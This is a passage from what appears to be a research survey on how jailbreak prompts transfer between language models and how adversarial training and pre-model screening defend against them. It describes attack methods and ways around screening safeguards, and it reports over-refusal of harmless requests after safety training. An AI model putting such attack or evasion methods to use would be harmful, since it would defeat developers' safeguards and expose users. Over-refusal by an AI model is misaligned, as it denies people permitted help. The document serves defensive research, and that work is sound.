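The training text mattered more for how often attacks on a model succeeded. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average success, though the uncertainty is large (12% to 70%). Two models with similar training text may therefore be about equally robust but have different weaknesses.

The exact figures may be unreliable because the judge only detected whether a model refused, and it missed many refusals. It put the average success rate at 53%, but an audit lowered that estimate to 28%. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the correction for noise, the gap in correlation between pairs with the same base model and pairs with only the same text was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, although the gap was at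 least as large at 150 and 300 million parameters.

### Where the studies agree

The prompts that work best on the source model also transfer best. Angell and colleagues found that a prompt's strength on the source model helped to predict whether it would transfer, and in the table above the most effective prompts lost less than a tenth of their success on a model with a different base model and different training text. An evaluator with many successful prompts should therefore start with the most reliable ones. The exact ranking is less dependable, since the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another model with the same training text only 27% of the time.

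Models that descend from the same base model also share many weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of an original model to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions, including versions not used to train the predictor. For descendants of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. This makes common ancestry a more likely reason that generators trained on Circuit Breakers worked on LAT. A team that needs a stand-in for a target should look first for a model with the same base, and only then for one with similar training text.

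### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would use two collections of text that differ in one relevant kind of material. In the bookshop example, one would include study guides to novels and the other would not, though both would reveal how the novels end. An evaluator would train several base models on each, because a single one could be unusual by chance, and give copies of every base model two kinds of safety training that differ in both method and examples. All the models would then receive the same prompts. The explanations predict different results:

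| Comparison | Shared data | Shared representations | Shared refusal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different text, same safety training | Study-guide prompts stop transferring | Transfer falls only if activations differ | Little change |
| Same base model, different safety training | Little change | Transfer falls only if activations differ | Transfer falls sharply |
| Same text and safety training, different base models | Little change | Transfer falls only if activations differ | Little change |

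Chang and colleagues have already made the last comparison, and agreement fell clearly. This result counts against the simplest forms of the data and refusal explanations, but it supports shared representations only if the base models' activations differ enough to account for the fall. Researchers can measure that difference without training new models, because Chang and colleagues have released the weights of theirs. The refusal explanation could also still be right if the same safety training produces different refusal mechanisms in different base models.

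They also replaced the safety data for three of the base models. The gap between pairs with the same base model and pairs with only the same text barely changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. But both figures compare models that had the same safety data, and the refusal explanation depends more on the correlation between two copies of one base model with different safety data. A correlation close to 0.98 would mean that the choice of safety examples hardly matters. If it were much lower, varying those examples might be a practical way to stop prompts from transferring.

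Such a test should include readable prompts from a generator as well as GCG suffixes. The prompts from the diffusion study would suit it well, because none of the tested models would have an advantage as their source.

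## Defensive training and screening with generated prompts

Developers can use a generator's prompts to train a model as well as to test it. They sample prompts, train the model to refuse the ones that work, and then test it on attacks not used in training. Without that last step, a lower attack success rate (ASR) might only mean that the model has learned to recognise one generator's style.

### What fixed training sets miss

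Adversarial training for language models usually starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. For each request, the algorithm searches for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This thoroughly covers inputs close to each listed request, but the same request in the past tense or another language may be far from anything on the list.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two sources of error. One is failing to find the worst perturbation of a given request, a problem that existing methods handle fairly well. The other is training on too few requests to represent all the prompts people could write. In the bookshop example, a chatbot trained on every misspelling of "How does the novel end?" might still reveal the ending to someone who asks for a study guide.

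### Training on a diffusion model's prompts

To supply the missing prompts, Hu and colleagues used the attack from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* to generate 1,000 prompts with LLaDA for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours. They tried these on the model they were about to train and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best. This gave 1,600 training prompts and took about 100,000 attempts on that model.

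Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), then perturbs these prompts as CAT does, by shifting the vectors that represent their tokens. For a prompt x, a harmful answer y and a perturbation δ, the main part of the loss is

max over δ of [ log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ].

The perturbation makes the harmful answer as likely as possible compared with a refusal, and training changes the model's weights to reverse this. A second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary chat prompts.

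Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss stays between −M and M, its average over generated prompts is within 2Mε of its average over real ones, where ε is the average total variation distance between the two distributions. As with the lower bound on coverage, ε is unknown. Keeping only 16 of every 1,000 prompts also means the training set no longer follows the distribution in the theorem.

They tested the trained models on JailbreakBench, with StrongREJECT as the judge and a threshold of 0.5. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours that at least one of the five attacks broke:

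| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 replies | Diffusion | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
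| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

On both models, DAT has by far the lowest ASR when a success by any attack counts. But nearly all of its advantage is against the diffusion attack, which produced its training prompts. Against the other four attacks, which were not used in training, DAT and CAT are within five points of each other on Llama. On Qwen, DAT does better than CAT against PAIR and Best-of-N, but about as well as MixAT. Hu and colleagues did not test the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method, so it is still unclear how much the training helps against natural prompts from other sources.

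The method needs the perturbations as well as the generated prompts, because the two protect against different attacks. Without the perturbations, Best-of-N still broke 88% of behaviours on Llama.

The main drawback is over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and compliance with them fell by 20 points on Llama and 28 on Qwen. On Llama, CAT and DAT had the same compliance, so DAT's extra protection against the diffusion attack didn't require more refusals. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to comply nearly as often as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods, which the diffusion attack mostly defeats.

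Llama's general ability hardly changed. Qwen's score fell from 78.9% to 77.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 86.2% to 81.6% on an easy set of science questions. CAT reduced each of these scores by less than a point.

When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's ASR on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, in a version that complied with about 40% of XSTest prompts. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective left the ASR at 61%. They take this as evidence that the training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. A simpler explanation is that a model learns little from prompts it already refuses. Training on 16 successful paraphrases per behaviour would help distinguish between these explanations.

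### A defence trained on a generator's rewrites

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a different kind of generator to supply the prompts. It rewrites harmful requests and learns by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1 8B, without any examples of jailbreaks. Its reward is

(how harmful the answer is) × (how well the answer fulfils the original request),

so a rewrite that drifts to a milder request earns little. They then trained Llama to refuse about 800 successful rewrites, along with the original requests, and mixed in harmless prompts to limit over-refusal.

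They tested the trained model on five attacks that the training had not used: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, a set of persuasion techniques, and translation into languages with little training data. The mean StrongREJECT score fell by 43%, which is better evidence of generalisation than a test on the generator's own prompts. But on JailbreakBench, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

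The trained model refused none of 100 everyday instructions, but its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. It also refused more XSTest prompts, especially those involving fiction or role play. This side effect is predictable if the generator relied on fictional framings, because the model may have learned to refuse the framing itself.

### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

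A test on stored prompts can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts that made the bookshop's chatbot reveal an ending, 90 asking for study guides and 10 for lesson plans. The developer trains the chatbot to refuse study guides, and the success rate on the stored prompts falls from 100% to 10%. An attacker who notices the change will ask only for lesson plans and succeed as often as before.

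In *CHASE*, JailbreakBench's stored PAIR prompts never succeeded against the trained model. When PAIR generated new prompts and could revise them after each refusal, the training reduced its mean harm score by only 20% to 28%. The two results use different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent open model, using HarmBench. Their own defence turns each harmful failure into a written rule, which the model can consult later:

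| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored adversarial prompts | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| X-Teaming, adapting | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, adapting | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3 reduced the success of stored prompts by about two thirds and of X-Teaming by a fifth, but hardly affected AutoDAN-Turbo. Adaptation can't explain the whole difference, because the adaptive attacks were also much stronger without any defence. A cleaner comparison would run one attack on the undefended model, replay its successful prompts on the defended model, and then rerun the whole attack on the defended model.

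Developers still need fixed tests as well as renewed attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that attacks held out from training measure how well a defence generalises, while a renewed attack measures whether the defence has only moved the weakness elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues used a ready-made set of 1,024 diffusion prompts and did not retrain the generator against the model that DAT produced, so their results don't answer the second question. The coverage formula suggests how much retraining could matter. If DAT lowers α for some behaviour to 0.0002, the original generator has a 19% chance of at least one success in 1,024 draws. If retraining the generator then raises α tenfold, to 0.002, the chance becomes 87%.

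A tenfold rise is plausible, since IHO's training reduced the attempts needed by more than tenfold in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. However, none of the hardened models in that paper had trained on diffusion prompts, and DAT might hold up better because its training included many of the prompts such a generator starts from. Until someone runs the test, the 32% on Llama and 14% on Qwen are best read as results for an attacker who doesn't adapt.

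### Small models as an early warning

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen prompts before they reach it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses transfer as a warning signal. A prompt that can jailbreak a large model may also draw a harmful answer from a very small one, which takes little time to run.

One safeguard uses a draft model with about 130 million parameters to write 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it classifies more than 15% of the answers as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise, the system sends the prompt to the target model and does not check that model's answer.

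Cai and colleagues compared this with using Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, for GCG and AutoDAN attacks on three large models. With the better draft model, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN. They don't say clearly whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. On Llama 3 70B, checking the prompt alone missed 28% of AutoDAN's prompts. With an 8% reduction, the safeguard would still miss about 26% if the reduction is relative, or 21% if it is in percentage points.

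AutoDAN's weak result is expected given its low transfer rates. When a prompt doesn't transfer to the small model, that model's drafts are harmless and the prompt passes the screen. For some pairs of models, up to 88% of GCG's prompts also worked on the small model. Most of AutoDAN's rates were below 20%, and its prompts for one of the large models hardly transferred at all.

Partial transfer may not be enough to trigger the safeguard either. Cai and colleagues argue that even one unsafe draft in 20 is a sign of attack, but their 15% threshold requires at least four. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the safeguard blocks the prompt only 13% of the time, compared with 89% if the chance is 30%. Blocking on a single unsafe draft would catch more attacks, but it raised the number of false alarms.

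Some attacks may go undetected because the draft model is too weak to carry them out. A small model that wasn't trained on a particular novel can't reveal its ending, whatever the prompt. The same would apply to a prompt in a cipher or language that the small model can't read.

The safeguard wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own and much less than the 12% for a perplexity filter. The 2% may be too low, because in a separate analysis in the paper the rate was 5% with a slightly more lenient threshold, which should have produced fewer false alarms. The harmless prompts were also ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, which are an easier test than requests like those in XSTest.

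Rejecting an attack took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for checking the prompt alone. Checking the target's finished answer took from about 9 seconds to more than five minutes, because the target had to write it first. Cai and colleagues report that the safeguard added 0.59% to the total waiting time for harmless prompts. The same delay would be a larger percentage if the target answered faster.

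An attacker could search for prompts that work on the target but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues write down a loss for such a search but don't run it. They argue that it would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. That is an obstacle for gradient search, but not for a generator that learns from a judge's scores. Blocked prompts would score zero, and training would steer the generator towards prompts that pass, as IHO's training did on targets with detectors. Checking the target's answers as well would make the attack harder, but would use up some of the time saved.

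### Testing diffusion models before release

Developers of diffusion models could also try to avoid releasing strong generators. Lüdke and colleagues propose testing models before release to see whether they can turn harmful answers back into working prompts. If a model can, they suggest suppressing this ability or releasing only instruction-tuned versions, which performed poorly as generators.

Once the idea is public, the attack needs no training and little expertise, so only the base weights are hard to get. Developers can test for this risk by sampling prompts from a diffusion language model and trying them on open models, which requires few resources. Introducing this test is easier now than it will be later because few strong diffusion language models exist yet.

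Withholding base weights is less certain to work. Anyone with an instruction-tuned model's weights can train it further, perhaps on ordinary text with the prompts masked, and might restore the lost ability. A useful test would therefore include trying this with modest computation. Attackers also have weaker substitutes, such as paraphrases by an uncensored left-to-right model.

The proposal doesn't consider the harm to open research, which could be considerable. Researchers use base models to study what pretraining teaches and to build versions for other purposes, and instruction tuning would change the properties they want to measure. It would also hinder defensive work. Hu and colleagues generated DAT's training prompts with the public base version of LLaDA, and under a strict form of the proposal they might have had no such model to use.

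The base weights of LLaDA, LLaDA-MoE and Dream are already public and a new rule cannot recall them, so withholding another model about as strong as LLaDA-MoE would deny attackers very little. Withholding makes more sense for a future model that is clearly better than the public ones at generating adversarial prompts. A developer could test for this by comparing how many prompts each model needs per success on the most robust targets available, with people checking the answers. Before releasing the model, the developer could also give the successful prompts to the makers of chat models, so that they have time to train against them.
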